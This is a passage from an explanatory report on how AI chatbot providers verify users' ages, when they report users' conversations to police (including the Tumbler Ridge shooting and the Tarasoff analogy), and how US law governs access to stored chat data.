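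With this kind of check, a verified defender like Ines might get an answer where an anonymous user would be refused, because the company knows whom to hold responsible. The check also creates a file that links a real name to an interest in breaking into computers. People who do this work for a living may not mind, since their employers and clients already know about it. A student or journalist researching the same subject has more reason to hesitate.

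### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI announced its age checks in September 2025, after the parents of Adam Raine sued the company over ChatGPT's part in his suicide. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* discusses the announcement alongside several such cases. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote that the company puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. It would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, treat users as under 18 when in doubt, and ask for an ID in some cases or countries. He called the ID request "a privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff".

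OpenAI began rolling out the prediction model to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in January 2026, with the EU to follow some weeks later. The model uses the signals that moved Ines's account to the teenage version, such as her hours of use, along with the user's stated age, which isn't enough on its own because a 14-year-old can type any date of birth. OpenAI says in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that running the system helps it learn which signals improve accuracy, and that it refines the model with what it learns. It therefore uses people's behaviour both to classify them and to improve how it classifies others.

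A user treated as under 18 keeps the account but gets a more restricted ChatGPT. Besides the limits on roleplay and dieting content, OpenAI reduces graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and viral challenges that might encourage dangerous behaviour, and it stops showing advertisements. A parent with a linked account can manage some settings but can't read the conversations.

Behavioural signals depend on past use, so they cannot determine a user's age on first contact. Rescorla and colleagues consider them less suitable as the main check for this reason. OpenAI defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it has incomplete information. This protects new teenage users, but adults who rarely use ChatGPT may also get the safer version because they give the system less evidence of their age. The prediction can change later, so an account that has been in adult mode for months may switch.

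OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has confirmed the user's age. Users can also write to OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction, but OpenAI does not say on its help page what happens if they do. In practice, users who don't want OpenAI to infer their age from their habits have to show a vendor their face or passport instead.

### How many adults does a good predictor misjudge?

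OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates for age prediction, though the help page says it "is not perfect". Those rates matter because even a low one can affect many people. Suppose a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its predictor catches 90% of the minors and misjudges only 5% of the adults. It would still mistake 4.5 million adults for minors.

| | Users | Flagged as under 18 | Treated as adults |
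| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minors | 10 million | 9 million | 1 million |
| Adults | 90 million | 4.5 million | 85.5 million |
| Total | 100 million | 13.5 million | 86.5 million |

Of the 13.5 million flagged users, 4.5 million are adults. So one flagged user in three is an adult, although the predictor is right about 95% of adults. The reason is the base rate. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so a small error among adults produces a large number of people. In general, if A is the number of adults, M the number of minors, f the share of adults misjudged and d the share of minors caught, then

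adults' share of the flagged = fA / (fA + dM)

If only 2 million of the 100 million users were minors, the same predictor would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults, so 73% of those flagged would be adults. The smaller the share of minors on a service, the more adults the predictor wrongly flags for each minor it identifies.

A company can also choose how to treat users whose age is uncertain. Giving them the teenage version might raise the share of minors caught from 90% to 95%, and the share of adults misjudged as minors from 5% to 10%. In the original example, the service would then catch another half a million minors and flag another 4.5 million adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. In ChatGPT, an adult in teen mode loses some content and features, which is a modest harm for most people, while a missed minor may see material that OpenAI considers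 dangerous. The trade-off looks worse once the adults start to verify their age, because each must hand over an image of their face or a document that the company would not otherwise have asked for.

### The way back to adult mode

When Persona asks for both a selfie and an ID, it checks the date of birth and compares the selfie with the ID's portrait. The list of common documents is longer than Anthropic's and includes residency and work permits, though what Persona accepts varies by country. Someone who can't take a selfie can use an ID instead.

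In Italy, Persona may ask for both a live selfie and a government ID. The other rules are the same there, including deletion of the pictures within seven days.

The seven-day limit reduces how many pictures could be stolen at once. If all 4.5 million misjudged adults in the example verified, spread evenly over a year, and Persona kept each picture for the full seven days, it would hold pictures of about 86,000 of them at any moment (4.5 million × 7 ÷ 365). If it kept each picture for a year, it would hold pictures of all 4.5 million by the end of the year.

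PlayStation's *Age verification frequently asked questions* says that its vendor, Yoti, deletes a user's facial geometry data as soon as verification is complete, and that PlayStation receives only the result. OpenAI does not explain why Persona needs up to a week to delete data. The delay may allow time to handle failed checks or investigate fraud, but estimating age from a selfie doesn't require it.

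OpenAI also receives a date of birth or an age prediction, which it stores under its general privacy policy after the pictures are deleted. A yes-or-no confirmation that the user is over 18 would be enough to remove the teen protections. A date of birth does benefit teenagers in one way, because OpenAI can move their account to the adult version on their eighteenth birthday without another check.

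Users have to trust the vendor even when it passes on little information. Rescorla and colleagues note that a separate vendor ordinarily learns who the user is and which service the user wants. No technical barrier stops the vendor and the service from combining what they know, and users can't tell whether they have.

### How accurate are age estimates from faces?

NIST runs the main public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on millions of photographs of people whose true ages it knows, taken from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. Yoti takes part. Persona, which ChatGPT uses for its selfie check, is not among the developers in the results up to August 2025, so those results don't show how accurate the check is.

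The basic measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true age. On visa photos, the best result improved from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. For people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration office photos, the mean error by August 2025 ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

An error of two or three years matters much more when telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old than when telling a 40-year-old from a child. Services therefore set a "challenge age" above the legal limit, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age before selling alcohol. With a challenge age of 25, the software accepts only people it estimates to be 25 or older, and everyone else must prove their age another way. The following figures from Hanaoka and colleagues show the share of people in office photos whom three algorithms estimated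 to be at least 25.

| True age | Regula | Yoti (latest version tested) | Hangzhuo AIlu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

The share of 17-year-olds who get through depends heavily on the software. It would be about one in 40 with Regula's algorithm and more than half with Hangzhuo AIlu's. The lower rows show the effect on young adults. Yoti's algorithm accepts 8.7% of 18-year-olds, so the other 91% would have to prove their age in some other way, although they are old enough. More accurate software doesn't help them, because a correct estimate of 18 is still below the challenge age of 25. Raising the challenge age to 28 reduces the share of 17-year-olds Yoti's algorithm accepts to 1.9%, but even more adults in their twenties would then have to prove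 their age another way.

Errors also differ between groups. Most algorithms make larger errors with women than with men. At a challenge age of 25, Yoti's algorithm let through 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 5.6% of girls. In Hanaoka's results from spring 2025, on good-quality photos of people aged 14 to 30, the average error was smallest for men born in Eastern Europe, at 1.8 years, and largest for women born in East Africa, at 3.3 years. Even an algorithm from Innovatrics, among the most accurate overall, estimated 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 0% of boys the same age born in Eastern Europe.

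NIST compares accuracy across six regions of birth, as a stand-in for ethnicity, rather than by skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues say that recovering skin tone from photographs is technically problematic, and that face software should respond to many other features anyway, such as jaw shape or cheekbone height. The differences between regions are real, but NIST's figures can't show how much of them comes from skin tone.

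In February 2026, Biometric Update reported that an algorithm from ROC had reduced the error in age estimates to 2.9 years for West African women and 2.5 for West African men, the lowest of any submission for either group. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May, average errors and the gaps between groups were falling among new submissions. In the test with a challenge age of 25, the best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% of underage people. Another wrongly turned back 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, among the lowest such rates so far.

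Selfies taken at home may give worse results than these photographs. The border photos are the closest to selfies in NIST's collection, since officers take them with a webcam and they vary more in contrast and head position. Yoti's algorithm had an error of 4.3 years on these for people aged 18 to 24, compared with 3.3 on the office photos. NIST's main tests also leave out make-up, disguises and deliberate attempts to fool the camera. But a user at home can usually try again in better light, which the people in NIST's photos could not do.

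### Who cannot pass

Some adults will fail every check a service offers. Many people have no government photo ID, and Rescorla and colleagues conclude that a practical system must accept several kinds of evidence because no single kind works for everyone. They also recommend letting users choose, since a user who picks the most private method reveals less than one who must go through the methods in a fixed order. OpenAI offers some choice, but the options depend on the user's country.

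Anthropic's identity check requires an ID document, with no alternative. This excludes people whose only valid ID is on their phone, whose passport has expired, or who have only a temporary paper ID while they wait for a card. The check also requires a phone with a camera. OpenAI tells people whose computer has no camera to use another device, or to use a government ID if they can't take a selfie at all. In Italy, Persona may require both a selfie and an ID, and OpenAI's help page doesn't cover what happens there to people who can't take a selfie. Adults who were moved out of adult mode by a new age prediction can verify at any time, but others have to check their settings to see whether they have the option.

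Face matching can also fail people whose face has changed since their passport picture, through illness, injury, surgery or gender transition. They may score below the threshold although the document is theirs. Anthropic lets users try again, use a different ID, and contact the company if they still can't verify. Contacting the company may lead to a person looking at the pictures, a further intrusion on someone who has already had to show their face to a machine.

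The consequences of failing a check depend on the service. Rescorla and colleagues distinguish between safer defaults, which change what a user sees, and blocking, which keeps the user out. ChatGPT's age prediction applies safer defaults, so an adult who can't verify their age can usually keep using the teenage version, although OpenAI warns that some accounts may get a separate notice requiring verification by a deadline. On Claude, a user who fails a check can lose a feature, an appeal or the whole account. A 19-year-old refugee with a temporary paper permit would probably look too young to pass a face check with a challenge age of 25, and Anthropic does not accept the permit.

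## When does an AI company report a user to the police?

Once an AI company has flagged a conversation and identified the user, it can give the police the conversation and the user's identity. American law requires it to report sexual images of children. When a user seems to be threatening violence, the company decides whether to report the user, under rules it writes and can change.

### Child abuse reports, which the law requires

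OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit organisation that reviews the reports and sends them on to the police. OpenAI explains in its figures for early 2025 that a report can include the material itself and details of the user and the child. US law requires companies to report apparent abuse they find, but doesn't require them to look for it.

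OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one picture, so this total is not a count of offenders. A change in a company's automated moderation can also raise the number of reports, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

Voluntary referrals, in which OpenAI tells the authorities about possible violence, are far rarer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports more than 200 between July and September, a little over two a day. They also take more judgement, because a sentence about killing someone may be a plan, a scene from a novel or an angry outburst. A reviewer who finds a known abuse image doesn't have to work out what the user meant, because possessing the image is already a crime.

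### OpenAI's rule for threats, and how it has changed

OpenAI disclosed its practice in August 2025, partway through *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post on users in distress. According to the post, a small team trained on the company's usage policies reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban the account. If the team found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI said it "may refer it to law enforcement". It did not refer self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

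The rule has changed several times since. The table draws on OpenAI's statements and, for the last two rows, on Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
| --- | --- |
| August 2025 | It may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but not about self-harm |
| September 2025 | If a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, it will try to reach the parents and, failing that, will contact the authorities if harm is imminent |
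| February 2026 | A user need not have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack; mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
| April 2026 | It notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| July 2026 | Parents with a linked account get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT will be able to end chats that show a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several |

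The April wording seems to set a lower bar for reporting users than the August 2025 wording. It changes "may refer" to "notify" and "threat" to "risk", and it drops "serious physical", although it adds "credible". Outsiders can't tell how much this changed in practice, because OpenAI rates the riskiest cases by "structured criteria" that its statement doesn't include.

OpenAI announced the more flexible criteria in February 2026 but had adopted them some months earlier. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

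The exception for teenagers depends on OpenAI knowing which users are teenagers. When a teenager writes about suicide, human reviewers decide whether to notify the parents, and the notice may arrive hours later, according to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*. If the age predictor mistakes an adult for a minor, the same rule could in principle apply, but OpenAI would have no parent to call first. In April, OpenAI announced that adults would be able to name a trusted contact, whom it could notify instead of the police.

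OpenAI has a separate policy for police requests. It lets the company release data if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the data are needed to prevent that harm (OpenAI, 2025). This wording doesn't exclude danger to the user, so police who are already looking for a suicidal adult may get information that OpenAI would not have volunteered.

### Anthropic and Google

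Anthropic also reports users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two voluntary reports within six weeks and says Anthropic had published no threshold for either. In one, a San Francisco user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Almost any company would call the police about that, so the case reveals little about how Anthropic handles threats against strangers.

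Google's general privacy policy has long allowed the company to share personal information when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect the safety of its users or the public. The clause covers all of Google's services and would permit a report about a Gemini chat, but it doesn't specify what sort of chat would lead to one. OpenAI's published rule is more specific, and it came under close public scrutiny after a mass shooting in Canada.

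### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Her chats described several scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some employees thought the chats showed a real intent to commit violence, and several urged senior managers to alert the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the chats did not meet its threshold for reporting a user to the police, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

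On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five pupils and an educational assistant from the local secondary school. She then killed herself.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February and threatened to legislate if the company didn't quickly improve its safety protocols, Carrier Management (2026) reported. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She confirmed that a human had reviewed the account in June and considered a referral, but said that OpenAI had not found "credible and imminent planning". She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became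 public.

O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated system's thresholds. She added that if OpenAI discovered the June account today, it would refer it to the police under the newer criteria.

By her account, OpenAI had begun revising those criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. But looser criteria apply only to new flags unless someone reviews the old ones. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Solomon asked for such a review and that Altman told him reassessments were already under way. The company can reassess conversations only if it has kept them, which is a real safety argument for long storage. But it also means that a conversation a reviewer once judged not worth reporting can lead to a police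 visit months later.

More than seven months passed between the ban and the attack, so a reviewer who decided in June that no attack was imminent may have been right. To catch a similar case, OpenAI would have to interpret "imminent" loosely and report people who seem dangerous but have no immediate plan. Far more people fit that description, and most of them will never attack anyone.

The ban may have made things worse, because OpenAI could no longer monitor the one account it knew about. Banning a possible attacker without telling anyone protects the company's service but does little for the people in danger.

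In April Altman apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. It also notes that OpenAI published a statement on community safety a few days later that did not mention the town.

### The lawsuits and the missing chats

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI for negligence in a federal court in California at the end of April (Sagan, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*). Another 30 plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the claims against OpenAI and Altman to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

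Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia announced its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leaders refused. It also alleges that "one telephone call" could have prevented the tragedy, and that OpenAI advertised protections that were inadequate and unenforced. No court has tested these allegations. O'Leary had conceded that OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the first account and missed a second, but she did not mention in her letter a recommendation to call the police.

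The previous week, OpenAI had asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools, and because many witnesses and records are there. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, says in response that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

The public has never seen what Van Rootselaar wrote or how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI refused to give the chats to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner also asked for information, including details of ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. When OpenAI did not comply, the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company in September to provide the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to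 La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). OIPC's *Newsroom*, the commissioner's news page, dates the announcement of the challenge to 27 October.

So OpenAI is telling a Californian court that British Columbia is the better place to obtain evidence, while contesting a demand for evidence in British Columbia. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a regulator's order is different from a trial. But until a court forces disclosure, outsiders can't judge whether the June 2025 decision was reasonable given what the reviewers knew. The commissioner may not settle that question either, because the investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal data in its answers, including the possibility that those answers influence behaviour.

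### The therapist's duty as a model

Sometimes an AI company is the only one to know about a danger. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article (the title means roughly "the first person arrested after an AI reported him"), describes a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida. He told ChatGPT that he would wait outside his former girlfriend's gym with flowers and, if she would not take him back, shoot her and then himself. He also said that she didn't know about the threats.

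OpenAI's software flagged the chats, its reviewers read them, and the company informed the FBI. The FBI passed the chats to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared them with texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, with an ankle monitor for the first two years. It is hard to argue that OpenAI should not have told the FBI.

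The usual legal model for a duty to speak up in such cases is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He asked the campus police to detain the student, but they questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

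Her parents sued, and California's Supreme Court held that therapists owe a duty to the possible victim as well as to the patient. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify.

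OpenAI resembles the psychologist in that a trained person had read alarming words and had to decide whether to tell anyone. But the company had an exact written record, while a therapist would have had only notes and memory. A therapist who speaks up also breaks a professional duty of confidence, whereas OpenAI tells users that its staff may read flagged chats.

However, American law doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist accepts a patient, examines them and sees them repeatedly. ChatGPT's users have no such relationship with the reviewers, whom they never meet. The plaintiffs can reply that many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. OpenAI lends that reply some support by citing the private nature of the conversations as its reason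 for not reporting self-harm.

The reviewer is also in a much weaker position than a therapist. O'Leary writes of hundreds of millions of users, so even if only a small share of conversations are alarming, there are many of them, and reviewers can follow up only a few in depth. Suppose Ines, the invented network engineer, asks ChatGPT to help with a thriller whose heroine poisons a client. A therapist would ask her about it, listen to her tone and see her again next week. A reviewer has only the text, which may look like a plan if Ines thought it was obvious that she was writing a novel and never said so.

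A reviewer in another country probably doesn't know whether a user owns a gun, has a history of violence or lives near the school in the story. Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats, according to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa. That might lead to better decisions, but it would also give another group of strangers access to the chats.

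Even a therapist's duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. California's narrower rule applies only when there is an identifiable victim, so it would probably not have required a warning if the chats described scenarios but named no one. Calling the police may also fail to prevent a death. In the Tarasoff case, the psychologist had called them before Tarasoff was killed.

The analogy to *Tarasoff* works best for a narrow duty that begins once a human reviewer has concluded that a user is dangerous. *Tarasoff* also covers dangers that a therapist "should have" determined, and that part fits AI companies badly. It would make a company liable for threats it failed to notice, giving it a strong reason to read more of everyone's conversations and keep them longer.

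### What a report can do to the person reported

OpenAI's announcement in August 2025 made many people angry, as Al-Sibai reported in Futurism. Some readers objected that armed officers often make a mental health crisis worse. Earlier that year, police had killed a man in an AI-related psychotic crisis, according to *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Critics also worried about accuracy, how responders would find a user's location, and swatting, in which someone makes a false report to send armed police to another person's home.

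A report is of little use to the police unless they can find the user. To help them, a company may have to hand over the account's email address, payment details or IP address, which can show roughly where a device is connected. These details can lead to the wrong home, for example if the user was on someone else's wifi, and armed officers may then arrive at the door of people who have never used the chatbot. Someone who gets into another person's account can also type threats there to have police sent to the owner's home, a form of swatting that needs no phone call. Identity checks would reduce some of these errors, but the company would have to collect a passport from everyone.

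Once the police have a copy of the chats, the AI company's deletion rules no longer apply to it, and it can pass between agencies. In a Brazilian case that Rijo describes, OpenAI informed the FBI, which forwarded the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police then arrested a farmer, whom they accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

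His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission matters whatever the verdict, because the replies can show police whether a conversation was role-play, a story or a request for practical help.

OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, although his guilt is in dispute. It does not break down its figure of more than 200 referrals by country or type of threat, or say how many led to arrests or charges, so the figure doesn't show how many referrals were mistaken. Mistakes are also unlikely to come to light on their own. Journalists can find court papers after an arrest, but there may be no public record if officers question a mistakenly reported novelist at home and leave.

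OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, and Rijo notes that the company will decide which findings are "meaningful" enough to share. The share of referrals in which the police found no danger would be among the most useful figures to include, especially because violent attackers are such a small fraction of users that even careful reviewers will suspect many innocent people.

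Fear of being reported may cause harm even when no report is made. A man with violent thoughts may stop telling ChatGPT about them, and so lose the chance that it will calm him down or persuade him to get help. Huxiu raises this worry in connection with *Tarasoff*, a case in which a student stopped seeing his psychologist after the campus police questioned him.

### Should the law require referrals?

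US law on stored communications lets a company voluntarily share a user's data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for doing so, as Huxiu notes. Companies therefore largely decide for themselves whether to report a threat.

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian politicians and scholars called for more than internal review by AI companies. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Solomon as saying that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake" and reports that the justice minister hinted at a change in the law. In a memo to the government, Owen and Hayes proposed bringing chatbots under a revised Online Harms Act. CIPPIC argues for enforceable legal duties because OpenAI had made promises without explaining how it would keep them.

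A legal duty to report threats could replace companies' private criteria with public ones that apply to every company. But if a company faces a lawsuit for each threat it fails to report and no penalty for a mistaken report, it will report users whenever it is in doubt, including innocent ones.

The American rule on child abuse material is a more limited model. It requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A similar rule for threats would have required OpenAI to report the user if, as British Columbia alleges, its reviewers had concluded that the police should be told. But a company could avoid this duty by employing fewer reviewers or telling them not to record their conclusions. Closing that gap by requiring companies to search for threats would force them to scan private conversations.

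## Who else can obtain the data?

When an AI company reports a user to the police, its own staff decide what to send. Outsiders can also obtain conversations without the company deciding to send them, as long as someone has kept a record. Police and intelligence agencies can demand them, opponents in a lawsuit can ask a judge for them, a buyer can acquire them if the company goes bankrupt, and thieves can steal them.

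### What the police need for each kind of record

Congress passed the main US law on stored digital communications in 1986, with email and rented computer time in mind. The law generally requires a stronger justification for obtaining more revealing data.

| Demand | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or grand jury, without a judge | Name, address, payment details, login times and IP addresses |
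| Court order for records | A judge, if specific facts suggest that the records matter to an investigation | Other account records, but generally not what the user wrote |
| Search warrant | A judge, if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Everything, including conversations |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Basic account and billing records, often with an order to keep the demand secret |

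A separate court, which sits in secret, can order companies to hand over conversations for foreign intelligence.

A detective trying to find out who asked Claude about ransomware could subpoena the name and payment details on the account of Ines, the invented network engineer, but would need a warrant to read her question. It is less clear whether the detective would need a warrant for a classifier score. The statute treats information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message as content, and a score that marks a conversation as a probable cyberattack arguably fits that description. If a court disagreed, police could learn roughly what Ines had asked without a warrant, possibly years after Anthropic had deleted the question.

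Police can also stop a deletion before they have a warrant. A written request requires the company to preserve existing records for 90 days, and the police can renew it for another 90. A company that promises to delete chats within 30 days must therefore keep them longer if police send a request before the chats are deleted.

Passport scans probably have less legal protection than chats. The verification vendor holds them, so an investigator can approach the vendor directly. A scanned document also looks more like an ordinary business record than a private conversation does.

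### Do users have a right to privacy in what they tell a chatbot?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the usual test has been whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) applies the later cases to AI. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers have no such expectation in the bank's records, and in 1979 it said the same about the telephone numbers people dial. These rulings form the third-party doctrine, under which the Fourth Amendment usually doesn't protect information that a person voluntarily gives to another party. Taken literally, the doctrine would cover every chatbot conversation, because the user sends each message to a company.

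Courts have since moved away from the literal version. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to read emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the FBI had needed a warrant to get a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies, even though the records belonged to the companies. The FBI had obtained 127 days of records, with about 100 location points a day, using a court order that required less than probable cause.

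According to de Mello Barreto, courts applying *Carpenter* tend to look at three things:

- how deeply the data reveal a person's life;
- how broad and comprehensive they are;
- whether their collection is inescapable and automatic.

Chatbot conversations fit the first well, since people tell chatbots things that location data could only suggest. They fit the second increasingly well as more people use AI. They fit the third least well, because a user decides to type each question, though de Mello Barreto expects this to matter less as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

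The factors apply differently to the records that safety measures create. Ines never chose to tell OpenAI that she might be a teenager. The system inferred it from her habits. Her predicted age therefore has a stronger claim to protection than her messages do on the third factor, but a weaker claim on the first, because an age group reveals little.

Even the broadest reading of *Carpenter* would only require the government to get a warrant. A judge who finds probable cause can still order the company to hand over an account's whole history, including conversations unrelated to the crime.

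### When does a company's scan become a government search?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so OpenAI can scan every conversation without a warrant and give the police what it finds. Users convicted after mandatory reports of child sexual abuse material have argued that the companies were acting for the police. Appeals courts have rejected this argument, for example in *United States v. Rosenow*, because the law requires companies to report the material they find but doesn't require them to search for it.

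If Congress required AI companies to scan all conversations for threats, that defence would probably fail. The scans would count as government searches, nearly all of them done without a warrant or any suspicion of the user. Defendants could ask judges to exclude the evidence, which might make dangerous people harder to convict.

Government encouragement can also turn a private search into government action. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railways to test workers for drugs and alcohol after certain accidents and safety violations. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government action because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared with it. The same question would arise if American officials put the kind of pressure on OpenAI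 that Canadian ministers did after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A general appeal to do more about violence probably wouldn't make a company's scanning government action, but an agreement on what to scan for, with results going to the FBI, might.

Whether police need a warrant can also depend on whether a company employee has looked at the data. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. An appeals court held that the officer who then opened them needed a warrant, because he saw more than Google had. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in a similar case a year earlier. If judges apply *Wilson* to chatbots, a company that has employees read flagged chats before reporting them would let the police read the same text without a warrant, though the review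 also protects users from the software's mistakes.

De Mello Barreto also considers requiring companies to keep records without requiring them to search. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 imposed this duty on banks, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records and partly because the duty covered only certain transactions. He thinks a similar law for AI would need stricter limits, because chats expose more than bank statements. His suggestions include scanning only for defined catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, deleting the data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves them, and barring the police from using them for lesser crimes. The last limit would matter most to ordinary users, since a system built to find bioterrorists would also turn up many admissions of lesser crimes such as tax evasion.

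### How often do governments ask?

OpenAI's transparency reports separately count demands for account details, demands for content and emergency requests. For the second half of 2024, the company reported receiving 71 requests and disclosing information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT has far more users now, so these figures are a historical baseline and don't indicate how many requests OpenAI currently receives. National security demands are harder to count because US law lets companies publish the numbers only in broad ranges and after a delay.

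A low count of data requests can also include requests that cover many people. In October 2025 Forbes described what it believed to be the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of child abuse sites, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had typed into ChatGPT, one of them about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character. The agents used the warrant to ask OpenAI who had written the prompts. A company can identify a user from prompts alone only if it can search its stored chats. These prompts were so odd that few people could have typed them, but a request for everyone who had recently asked for a poem about autumn would have produced a long list of innocent people.

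### The New York Times and the chats users had deleted

A lawsuit can affect people who have no part in it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles, and it suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall were likely to delete their chats.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered deleted and temporary chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and the logs of most API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, who had no logs to preserve. OpenAI had told users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, but for over four months it could not do so for the users covered by the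 order, who had not been consulted.

Two users tried to intervene, and one called the order a nationwide mass surveillance programme. Wang answered that directing a private company to retain documents for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. She was right that no government agency was reading the chats, but the users also had a point, because the order preserved records that a thief, a police force or another litigant could later try to obtain.

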